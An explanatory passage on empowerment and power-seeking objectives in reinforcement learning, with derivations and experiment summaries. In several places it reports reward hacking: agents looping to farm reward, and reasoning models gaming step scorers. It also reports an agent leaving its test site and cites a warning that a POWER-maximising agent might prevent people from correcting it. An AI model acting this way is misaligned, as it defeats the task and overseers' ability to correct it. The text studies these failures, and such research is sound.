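A place can matter because it opens up new possibilities. Jung and colleagues call such places gateways and give the example of the simulated taxi described earlier. The taxi's empowerment rises near a waiting passenger, near the destination, and at the centre of the grid, where it has the most room to move.

The scores rise only within two cells of a gateway, because a taxi two cells away needs two of its three steps to reach the gateway and the third to use it. A greedy taxi three cells away could still find the gateway, since it compares the scores of neighbouring cells. From further away, the gateway doesn't affect those scores, so the taxi would have to come closer for some other reason. Jung and colleagues mapped the scores but did not run a taxi that followed them, so how often such a taxi would find its passengers is untested.

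An agent with a short horizon can ignore a gateway that is far more valuable than anything nearby. Suppose G in the tunnel grid were replaced by a doorway to a hall with a thousand cells. The two-step counts in the room would not change, so the greedy robot would still not enter the tunnel. A longer horizon would let it consider the hall, but the calculation would take much longer.

### Bridges, islands and caves

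Salge and colleagues used a horizon of 15 steps in a world of blocks modelled on the computer game Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions: it could walk in four directions, take or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions, so the agent tried 1,000 random ones for each state and counted the different places where it ended up. Because the world had no noise, this count was an estimate of the agent's options. The agent then took the action that led to the state with the highest count, breaking ties at random.

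In one experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent started on the smaller side. Touching the lava killed the agent, after which its commands no longer moved it. It got no reward for crossing or for staying alive. Usually the agent took a block from the ground one step back from the stream, placed it over the lava and crossed. In the run shown, it finished the bridge within 50 turns. Carrying a block increased the number of places the agent could reach, because it could now put the block down and walk over it. Placing the block increased that number again. The far bank was a gateway, but this time it lay within the horizon, so each action raised the score and the one-step rule was enough to build the bridge.

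In another experiment, lava spread across the surface every five turns. The agent survived all of the roughly 50 trials. Most often it stood on a block above the lava, sometimes on an island so small that it then did nothing. In other runs it dug a cave and sealed the roof, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for touching lava would also have taught an agent to avoid it, but they argue that the same objective also produced bridges and tunnels, which would otherwise have needed separate rewards.

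The behaviour depended on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases, and a flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because digging down would have reduced its options by leaving it unable to come back up. Its score on the surface stayed high because it included all the places the agent could have reached by digging, even though the agent never used those options.

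The robot at the tunnel is in a similar position. It can reach G from M within its four-step horizon, so G adds to M's score, but entering G would reduce the score to zero. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent could return. Under that measure, G would add nothing to M's score, and the robot would have even less reason to be near G.

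More recently, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents in a larger world, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The player has 17 actions and gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. One policy learns a variety of skills, which, unlike fixed sequences of actions, can respond to what the agent observes on the way. A classifier infers from the results which skill the agent used, much as Mohamed and Rezende's network inferred the agent's actions. The resulting estimate of empowerment is the reward for a second policy, which learns to reach states from which the agent could use many skills.

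Early in training, these agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night when enemies appeared. Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. If health had counted, the agent would have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health as well as raise it. Salge and colleagues similarly counted only the agent's location, which directed it towards mobility. No one has to write a reward in either case, but the designer still steers what the agent achieves by choosing which outcomes count.

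### When control and the task coincide

Jung and colleagues observe that all three of their machines had survival-type tasks, in which the agent has to stay "alive" for as long as possible. Such a task has no end point, and failing it takes away the agent's options. The lava experiments have the same structure. In both cases, maximising control keeps the agent away from the states that the task rules out.

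Avoiding failure is enough for the bicycle, but a task with a target also needs that target to be at or near the empowerment maximum. How near depends on the tolerance. Suppose the target is a pole tilted 15 degrees from upright, and the agent keeps the pole upright because empowerment is highest there. The upright pole passes if the tolerance is 20 degrees, but if the tolerance is 5 degrees, it fails for as long as the agent runs.

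The agent also has to find the maximum. In a smooth system, neighbouring states have similar scores, so an agent that looks only a short way ahead can still reach a distant peak by following the slope around it. The pendulum and the acrobot have this property, though Jung and colleagues leave open exactly what conditions a system must meet to have it. Where there is no slope to follow, as around a remote gateway, the horizon must be long enough to include the new options.

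A greedy agent never enters an absorbing goal, whatever its horizon. In a world without noise, an agent beside the goal G can always either enter or stay outside. This choice gives it at least 1 bit of empowerment, which it would lose by entering.

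## Why control helps with most goals, and why that does not settle the question

An obvious objection to the claim that seeking control can block a goal is that control is useful for nearly every goal. An agent that acquires money, a charged battery and a working password ought to be better placed to finish almost any task. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means.

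Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea that control helps with most goals into theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across those goals.

### Average success over many goals

The measure is called POWER. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

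where R is a reward function, V* is the best return the agent could get from s under R, and E averages over a chosen collection of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's present position, over which it has no say. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in an absorbing state gets the same reward for ever, which averages 0.5, so its POWER is 0.5. If it can choose between staying in its state and moving permanently to one other, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If it can visit the other state but has to come back each time, its POWER lies in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

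In the tunnel grid, with γ close to 1, the robot can go from any cell except G to the best of the 29 cells and stay there. The best of 29 random numbers averages 29/30, so the room and the tunnel both have a POWER of about 0.97, while G has 0.5. Empowerment over a long horizon gives the same ranking.

### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern what is best for most reward functions. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a family of reward functions. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members satisfy it as violate it.

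According to one theorem, if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, the first action is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. A second theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, these agents end up in the larger of two sets of possible final behaviours, so they tend to avoid states they can't leave. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's own score.

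The tunnel grid shows how control can help with most goals but not with the one the robot has been given. The robot's task gives it a reward of 0 in G and −1 in every other cell. Shuffling those rewards produces 29 reward functions, each with a different cell as the target. The robot should stay out of G for 28 of them and go in only for the designer's task.

The other 28 goals don't support waiting in the middle of the room either. Each requires the robot to reach a different target cell, and only one of those cells is C. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot idling in the centre of a room: an agent that maximises average reward will tend not to stay in any particular spot, though it may well pass through. Almost no goal requires an agent to settle at C, even if doing so keeps its options open.

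The theorems assume an optimal agent that sees the whole state of a finite world with the right symmetries. They also depend on counting shuffled versions of a reward function equally, although designers don't pick reward functions at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that a designer can redirect from one target to another.

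Even for an optimal agent, the state with more POWER may lie on a longer route to its goal. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one branch has a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3. The first branch leads to three possible end states, and the second leads to two of the same three by a shorter route. Under a random reward function, the second branch is optimal two times out of three, because an agent heading for either of those two end states should take the shorter route.

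### Cases that empowerment misjudges

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER also measures control better than empowerment does, and they give examples of small worlds where empowerment measures it badly.

In one of them, the empowerment of a state depends on whether the horizon is an odd or an even number of steps, so it never converges as the horizon grows. The same is true of a hub with four arms if the agent has to move at every step. After one step from the hub, the agent can be in any of four places, so the hub's empowerment is 2 bits. After two steps it must be back at the hub, so the empowerment is 0 bits. POWER doesn't alternate in this way. With random rewards and γ close to 1, the agent moves back and forth between the hub and the best arm, and its POWER is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65.

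Their other example compares two worlds in which the agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a final one. In the first world, choosing the intermediate state also fixes the final one, while in the second the agent can choose them separately. Empowerment is the same in both because it counts only the states the agent could be in at the end of the horizon. But the second agent has more control over its path. With two choices at each stage and random rewards, it can collect an average total of 1.33, compared with 1.23 for the first agent.

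Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by measuring how much information the actions send into the whole path instead of into its end point. That would fix these examples but not the problem at G, because a robot in G has only one possible path and would still score zero.

### Gathering options and using them up

The objection does not distinguish between two reasons an agent might seek options. An agent with a fixed goal seeks them because one of them leads to the goal, while an agent rewarded for having options seeks them for their own sake. The two agents can behave identically for a long time.

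Suppose a robot can fetch a token from a cupboard and exchange it at a counter for any one of eight parts. Without the token it has one possible outcome. With the token it has nine, because it can also keep the token, and its empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. It can't reverse the exchange, so afterwards it has only one possible outcome again and its empowerment is zero bits.

A robot that needs the fifth part and a robot that maximises empowerment will both fetch the token from the cupboard, so someone who watched only that trip could not tell them apart. The first robot will then go to the counter and hand the token over, while the second will keep it.

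If an agent with a fixed goal has N options worth r₁ to r_N, the whole set is worth as much as the best option in it. The agent gets that full value by taking the best option, so it loses nothing by choosing. Extra options never make this agent worse off if it can get them without giving anything up. For an agent that maximises empowerment, the set is worth log₂ N, and an irreversible choice reduces that value to log₂ 1, which is zero.

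If a designer made POWER the objective, the second robot would behave the same way. POWER, too, averages over goals the robot doesn't have, and it falls when the robot commits to one of them. The theorems describe agents that seek POWER while pursuing some other reward.

### When waiting is worth its cost

An agent should keep its options open when it doesn't yet know what its goal is.

A delivery robot stands between two one-way doors. Its parcel is for either A, behind the left door, or B, behind the right door, and a message with the address will arrive at the next step. Each step carries a penalty of 1. If the robot goes through the wrong door, it needs ten extra steps to get round to the other side.

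Let c be the cost of waiting one step, D the extra cost of a wrong start, and q the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. If the robot starts now, it can expect to lose qD. If it waits, it loses c. Waiting therefore pays when

qD > c

If the two addresses are equally likely, qD is 5 and c is 1, so waiting saves 4 on average. Waiting breaks even when q is c/D, or 0.1, so a robot that is more than 90% sure of the address should go without waiting.

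Much of the value of waiting comes from the one-way doors. In an open room with A and B on opposite sides, a wrong first step adds only two steps, one out and one back. A robot that follows its best guess is wrong at most half of the time, so the expected delay, qD, is at most 1, and waiting never does better than starting right away.

When the message arrives, q falls to zero and the robot has nothing left to wait for. But its empowerment stays the same, because it can still go left, go right or stay, giving it three possible outcomes.

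| Robot's knowledge | q | Gain from waiting a step (qD − c) | One-step empowerment between the doors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally likely | 0.5 | 4 | 1.58 |
| A 95% likely | 0.05 | −0.5 | 1.58 |
| Address known | 0 | −1 | 1.58 |

An empowerment bonus would keep rewarding the robot for standing between the doors after it no longer needed to be there. Whether it then delivers the parcel depends on how the bonus compares with the reward the robot loses by delaying.

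Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out the general case. An agent doesn't know its true reward function, and a person will tell it at some later time. They compare it to a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait wherever many likely passengers are close. If the message has the same probability p of arriving at every step, the agent's best course until then is to maximise

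R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*(s, γ)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄(s) is the reward for state s averaged over all the goals the person might have in mind, and E[V*(s, γ)] is the average of the best returns the agent could get from s once it knew the goal. When p is high, the second term dominates and the agent positions itself to be ready for anything. When p is very low, the agent does best to work for the average reward and largely ignore what it might learn.

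The main difference from a permanent control bonus is that the agent uses R′ only until the message comes. After that, it follows an optimal policy for the goal it has been given, with no readiness term. The result also depends on the message arriving whatever the agent does. The paper warns that an agent maximising its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

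The same paper tested whether preserving options helps when a goal changes. One agent in a small grid world earned reward only for being at a goal. A second earned the same reward but lost a little whenever an action changed its ability to collect any of 20 randomly generated rewards. After ten steps, the experimenters replaced the goal with a new random reward function and calculated how much each agent could still collect. In a world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the second agent could collect more under 780 of 1,000 new reward functions. In a world where an agent could bump into a passing person, it could collect more under only 493. The experimenters could not explain the difference, but the clear advantage appeared where a mistake was irreversible, as the example of the doors would suggest.

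### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

The best evidence that control correlates with success in practice comes from software agents built on language models, which read text and reply with actions such as clicking a link. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) wanted to evaluate such agents without writing tasks and scoring rules by hand. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, they proposed that an agent's empowerment would indicate its general ability.

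They measured what they call effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Ordinary empowerment is the influence the agent could have with the best mix of actions, while effective empowerment is the influence its actual choices have.

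Many different sentences can describe the same situation, so the estimator first uses a pretrained language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers. A neural network then learns to pick out the observation that actually came later from a batch that includes observations from other runs. It does this once given only the present observation, and once given the agent's action as well. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to recognise, the action must have influenced it. The estimate is the average difference between the network's scores with and without the action.

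Song and colleagues tested the estimator on two games for which they could also calculate exact values by counting: a 5 × 5 grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimates put situations in much the same order as the exact values did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, counting had typical errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits in the two games, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the estimator.

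In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward. Telling the agents not to reason step by step before acting cut their empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and their rewards also fell. Longer memory raised both empowerment and reward, and a stronger model usually did too.

They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba. Newer models have since overtaken all four. On three of the four sites, empowerment and reward were strongly correlated, at 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, an online shop, the two had no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

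The reward in these correlations is discounted, so an agent earns more by finishing sooner. The results differ if we count only whether the agents finished. The table gives the share of tasks each OpenAI model completed, followed by its estimated empowerment in bits.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 15.5%, 0.50 | 12.8%, 0.69 | 15.0%, 0.55 |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 | 14.8%, 0.46 | 17.0%, 0.36 |
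| GitLab (software projects) | 11.1%, 0.42 | 14.4%, 0.51 | 12.2%, 0.38 |
| Reddit (discussion forum) | 4.7%, 0.42 | 14.2%, 0.71 | 17.1%, 0.39 |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on every site but completed the most tasks only on GitLab. On Reddit, the model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment of the three. The differences in tasks completed are only three to five on each of the other three sites, so they don't show that empowerment and completion diverge. But they suggest that much of empowerment's reported correlation is with speed.

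Song and colleagues discuss more striking exceptions. In the online shop, they suspect that the hard part was reasoning about prices, which being able to get around the site didn't help with. On the test copy of Reddit, Qwen had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3 but did badly at the tasks. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test copy for outside websites, many of them pages of the real Reddit. Its actions had plenty of influence on what it saw next, but that influence didn't help it complete the tasks.

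A customer-service test called τ-bench produced a similar failure. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with reward across three sizes of Qwen model, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where no model completed more than 7%, the order of their empowerment scores was reversed. The smaller models made up many kinds of invalid command and got back many kinds of error message, which the estimator counted as influence.

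Another test shows an agent gaining control as a means to its goal. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop administration site, so agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. The agents got no reward for logging in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid details and −0.09 when they typed invalid ones. (This estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) The agent logged in because it had a task to do on the site. An agent rewarded for empowerment would have had just as much reason to log in, but no reason to do the task afterwards.

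### From a correlation to an objective

All of these agents were pursuing tasks. An agent that understands a web page will choose actions that have an effect, and it will also complete more tasks. Its competence can explain both, so a designer can't infer from the correlation what would happen if an agent pursued effects instead of tasks.

Song and colleagues also cite a theoretical result, adapted from earlier work, that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on an agent's average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its expected reward. Because of the first assumption, this result, like the theorems about POWER, is about the average goal, so an agent could do well across 29 possible targets and never reach the one it was given.

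Another difficulty is that an agent can have high ordinary empowerment but low effective empowerment. A robot that stands still at C has 3.70 bits of two-step empowerment, but its effective empowerment is zero because its action never varies. A robot that always takes the same shortest path to G also has zero effective empowerment, while one that moves at random in the open room has more.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain why. If an agent's choices follow entirely from its goal and what it sees, its actions can send no information into the world except which goal it has. Sending more requires randomness, which an agent pursuing a goal tries to avoid. They conclude that maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities". In the two language-model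 games, the goal changed from run to run, so a capable agent would have acted differently from the same position in different runs. Song and colleagues may therefore have partly measured the pursuit of goals itself.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the state with the highest empowerment is also the best by a measure that correlates with empowerment. They generated 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 states in which eight actions led with varying probabilities to five outcomes, any of which could be the goal. States with higher empowerment tended to offer a better average chance of reaching the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Empowerment correlated more strongly, at 0.75, with how much an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome, but those two scores agreed on the best state in only 58% of the worlds. They point out that the set-up also favoured agreement,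 because every outcome was a possible goal and so any influence over outcomes was relevant.

Maximum empowerment may be worthless when it can include influence over things that don't matter to the goal. In one example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a machine decides which of the person's controls will work. The machine can connect either seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals or the controls that lead to the goals. The switches give the person eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which makes 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The controls that lead to the goals allow only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A machine that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore connect the switches, and the person couldn't reach any goal. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) has a simpler example, in which an agent's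 actions only set irrelevant bits, and every one of those bits counts towards its empowerment.

A direct test would train agents to maximise empowerment itself and also give them a task to complete. Ji and colleagues trained agents on empowerment in their survival game, but the empowerment reward set no particular task.

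## When an agent gains more by waiting than by finishing

An agent like those of Leibfried and colleagues maximises the discounted sum, over all steps, of a weighted task reward plus a weighted control bonus. Unlike the greedy robot, it looks far ahead and takes the value of the goal into account. It may still stand beside the goal for ever, because it receives the task reward only once but the control bonus on every step.

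### One reward against a stream of bonuses

The condition below is this text's own derivation and needs only ordinary discounting.

Put the absorbing goal G on open floor instead of at the end of the tunnel, with the robot in the next cell. The robot's one-step empowerment is then log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and in G it is zero. Let E be the empowerment where the robot waits, E_G the empowerment at the goal, β the weight on control, and R the reward for reaching the goal, already multiplied by the task weight. The robot gets R once, when it enters G. On every step it also gets β times the empowerment of the state it enters. Its returns are then

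enter now = R + βE_G/(1 − γ)

never enter = βE/(1 − γ)

and it never finishes if

β(E − E_G)/(1 − γ) > R

The robot could also wait for k steps and then enter. It would collect k bonuses, and after that the "enter now" return multiplied by γᵏ:

wait k steps = (1 − γᵏ) × (never enter) + γᵏ × (enter now)

The two multipliers add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the other two returns and can't be higher than both. With constant values, the robot either enters at once or stays out for good, unless the two returns are exactly equal, in which case every delay is equally good. If an agent waits fifty steps and then goes in, something else must explain it, such as a bonus that changes over time or randomness in its policy.

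The table gives the returns for a goal worth 100, with β = 1.

| Discount factor | Enter now | Wait ten steps, then enter | Never enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 113 | 232 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 122 | 2,320 |

The last column also shows how much the goal must be worth before the robot will enter. If a designer raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the robot plans further ahead, the goal must be worth ten times as much.

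Distance alone doesn't change the threshold. If every cell on the way gives the same bonus, the robot collects as much by walking to the goal as by waiting, and it loses nothing until it enters the goal. A tunnel raises the threshold because the bonus falls along the way. E should be the empowerment of the best place for the robot to wait, which may not be next to the goal.

A one-step control bonus can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, and Leibfried and colleagues use this limit to bound the value of any state. Their example was a 16 × 16 grid with nine actions, a goal reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95. If a goal in such a grid were absorbing and gave its reward only once, a robot beside it on open floor would get 2 for entering and about 63 for staying out (log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 per step, multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20). The task weight would have to be about 32 times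 the control weight before the robot went in.

They also studied a version in which the bonus depends on the information that the agent's own choices send, so the agent has to keep varying its actions. The best policy then gives every action some probability, but that probability shrinks exponentially as the action becomes less valuable. An agent that would never have finished under the earlier version may therefore finish, but hardly ever. Suppose four of a robot's five moves leave it as well placed as before and the fifth enters G for a reward of 10, with both weights at 1 and information in natural units. The robot enters G with a probability of about 1.8% per step at γ = 0.9 and about 10⁻⁵⁶ per step at γ = 0.99.

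Adding empowerment to the rewards of simulated robots helped in only some of Leibfried and colleagues' experiments. They remark that reward and empowerment may partly conflict if the reward function gives high rewards to states with low empowerment. An absorbing goal is the extreme case, because an agent that can't leave a state has no empowerment there.

### Deadlines

Suppose the robot knows that the run will stop after 50 steps, and that it gets nothing for the goal after that. At γ = 0.99, with the goal worth 100, the robot would never enter without the deadline, because it would give up future bonuses worth 232. With the deadline, it still waits as long as it can, for 49 steps, then enters on the last one, when it gives up only one bonus of 2.32 to get 100.

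The robot leaves itself spare time only if its moves can fail. If an attempt to enter works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and the bonus stays at 2.32, the best policy is to start trying when three steps remain. The robot then has a 99.2% chance of getting in. All this assumes that the state the robot observes includes the time left, since otherwise it can't tell the last step from any other.

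If the deadline is instead unknown, and the run has a 5% chance of stopping after each step, the robot should behave as if its discount factor were 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The goal then has to be worth only 39 for the robot to enter, so a robot with a goal worth 100 enters immediately.

### A cost for every step

Designers often charge the agent for time instead of paying it for arriving, as in the original tunnel task. Let c be the weighted cost of each step that the robot begins outside G. It now never finishes if

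β(E − E_G) > γc + (1 − γ)R

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the step cost and the goal reward, and as γ approaches 1, nearly all the weight is on the cost. Without discounting, and with no bonus at the goal, the robot finishes if the cost per step is more than the bonus per step, but no finite goal reward is enough if the cost is less. With discounting, even a small cost lowers the goal reward needed. At γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 2.32, a cost of 1 per step lowers it from 232 to 133.

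In the tunnel grid, a robot with a two-step horizon can collect a bonus of 3.70 bits per step in the room, while the task gives it a penalty of 1 per step. With equal weights, it stays in the room forever. It leaves C for the goal only if the task weight is above 4.69 at γ = 0.9, 3.78 at 0.99 and 3.71 at 0.999. Planning further ahead makes the robot more likely to finish here, because the penalties it avoids afterwards count for more relative to the bonuses it gives up in the tunnel.

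*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent maximising empowerment could get stuck on a controllable object with many settings, such as a switch, and proposes making every action use up energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable and its empowerment falls, so it has a reason to leave the switch and recharge. The paper does not test this in an experiment. The proposal also gives the agent a reason to recharge but not to complete a task, and once recharged, the agent could return to the switch.

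### Goals that open new options

The conflict disappears if finishing doesn't reduce the agent's control. Suppose the goal is to pick up a gripper that gives the robot eight possible outcomes per step instead of five. E_G is then 3 bits, the left-hand side of the condition is negative, and the robot picks up the gripper even if the task gives no reward. In the intermediate case where the goal leaves the robot with 1 bit, the goal has to be worth 132 at γ = 0.99, instead of 232.

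The new options increase empowerment only if they fall within the empowerment horizon. With a two-step horizon, even a far-sighted robot would have no reason to cross the tunnel to the thousand-cell hall imagined earlier, because the hall's open floor offers the same 3.70 bits of empowerment as the room.

### Learners that avoid the end of an episode

The best experimental evidence concerns per-step rewards in general, not empowerment, but it is relevant because the effect doesn't depend on what the bonus is for. Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, and software commonly treats everything after the end of an episode as worth zero. Any reward that is positive on every step therefore rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. True empowerment is never negative, so an empowerment bonus does this too.

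The problem is well documented in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's moves from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for moves that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. One common formula makes this reward always positive and another makes it always negative.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) analysed a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the expert's opening move before finishing. It gets almost no reward for going back, but it gets the reward for the opening move again. At γ = 0.99, the detour fails to increase the agent's total discounted reward only if the reward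 for the opening move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With the positive formula, it is about 63%, so the agent gains by taking the detour.

They then tried the positive formula on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations, the agent failed completely to reproduce the expert's behaviour. It succeeded when they let the discriminator also learn a reward for the absorbing state. This raised the value of E_G, because finishing no longer meant receiving zero for ever.

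Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this directly in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In five small grid worlds, they replaced the learned reward with a constant, so the agent got no information about the task. They trained three agents per condition and ran each one 20 times.

| Grid world | What ends the episode | Success with a constant positive reward | Success with a constant negative reward |
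|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors (only the red one counts) | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door (counts only after the red one) | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

An agent wandering at random in an empty room would sometimes step on the goal by accident, so zero successes in 60 runs suggest that the agents had learned to avoid it. Agents trained with the learned positive reward did hardly better. They succeeded 3% of the time in the empty room and never elsewhere, and their episodes ran to the time limit. The test shows that agents avoid ending an episode when that would stop a positive reward. But it included no separate reward for reaching the goal, so it doesn't show how large that reward would have to be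 for them to finish.

The last column shows the limits of a step penalty. It gives an agent a reason to end the episode, which means completing the task only if the episode can't end any other way. With four doors, the agent tended to open the nearest one. DoorKey had only one ending, but the success rate was still low, probably because a constant penalty doesn't indicate that the agent needs the key. A learned reward that could be positive or negative did best, with success rates of 91% to 100% across the five worlds.

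Jena and colleagues also calculated when looping is worthwhile for an agent. Suppose the agent gets a fixed reward for each move that matches the expert's and nothing for other moves. If it stops just before the goal and alternates between the two kinds of move, it gives up one reward now for a reward on every second step. Looping is worthwhile when γ is at least 0.618, which is far below the values designers normally use.

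The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated one-legged robot a constant positive reward, with no demonstrations and no training of the discriminator. Since falling ended the episode, the robot learned to stay up and reached about a third of the expert's score. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can end the episode early or keep moving between two states until time runs out. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards long episodes does well on the first and badly on the second. Leibfried and colleagues also tested their empowerment bonus on the one-legged robot. They compared it with other learning methods but not with a constant bonus, which might have produced some of the same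 gain.

Game-playing agents have also earned more by not finishing, through rewards that designers added to guide them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of such cases. In StarCraft II battles, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units and winning. In the boat race CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

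These are anecdotes without controlled comparisons, and some are weaker evidence than others. Many agents in the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points, but winning is so rare that they might not have won under any reward. The StarCraft case fits the condition more closely, because the agents could have finished, and finishing would have removed their source of reward.

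Language models trained to solve mathematics problems show a related failure. A second model scores each reasoning step, and the usual method adds up the scores. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that the model being trained can get a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its fixes caps the scores and then subtracts the cap, so most steps get zero and poor ones get a negative score. Another rewards only the change in score from step to step, so the rewards largely cancel out when added up.

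Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed models that wrote preparatory "thinking" steps and never solved the problem. These steps scored well, while attempts at a solution risked low scores for mistakes. Training collapsed at about step 25, and by step 80 the average result on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. This only partly resembles waiting beside a goal, because the models learned to prefer a kind of step that scored well, not to write longer answers.

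When Cheng and colleagues used the lowest step score instead of the sum, extra steps could no longer add to the return, and the best model averaged 49.3. But by training step 270 the model had failed in the opposite direction, giving empty answers or writing "Thank you", which the scoring model rated highly. When they also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3.

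## Goal-directed empowerment and the agent that stops before its goal

The robot described at the start, which stopped at the mouth of a tunnel, scores each state one move away for control and for progress on the task, then moves to the best one. It doesn't add up control bonuses over a long future. Catenacci Volpi and Polani published the method online in 2020 and in print in 2023. They wanted to keep an agent as empowered as its task allows and to measure how much control it loses by pursuing a goal.

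### Empowerment with a minimum standard

Goal-directed empowerment is ordinary empowerment with a constraint:

max I(A₁, …, Aₕ; Sₕ | start in s), subject to the average of Q(s, a) ≥ Q̄ₛ

The maximum is again over all ways of mixing sequences of h actions. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent carries out sequence a and behaves optimally afterwards. Q̄ₛ is the standard the designer sets for state s. The standard applies to the average, so a mix can include poor sequences if better ones make up for them. Communication engineers have long studied the same kind of problem. In EPFL's *Notes on Channel Capacity with Constraints* (2007), for example, each symbol a sender can transmit has its own cost.

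To solve it, Catenacci Volpi and Polani first compute the best achievable returns with a standard planning method. They then run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with one change. In the step that updates the probability of each sequence, they replace the exponent d(a), which measures how distinctive the sequence's outcomes are, with

d(a) + μQ(s, a)

The task weight μ (mu) is zero or more. At zero the result is ordinary empowerment, and as μ grows, the mix shifts towards sequences with high returns.

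The robot outside a sticking door shows the effect. Pushing gets it through half of the time, and waiting never does. Suppose that its task is to get through and that each step outside costs 1. Pushing until the door opens takes two steps on average, so pushing now has an expected return of −2, while waiting one step first has −3. With information in natural units in the exponent, the algorithm settles on these values:

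| μ | Probability of pushing | Average return | Goal-directed empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −2.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | −2.42 | 0.29 |
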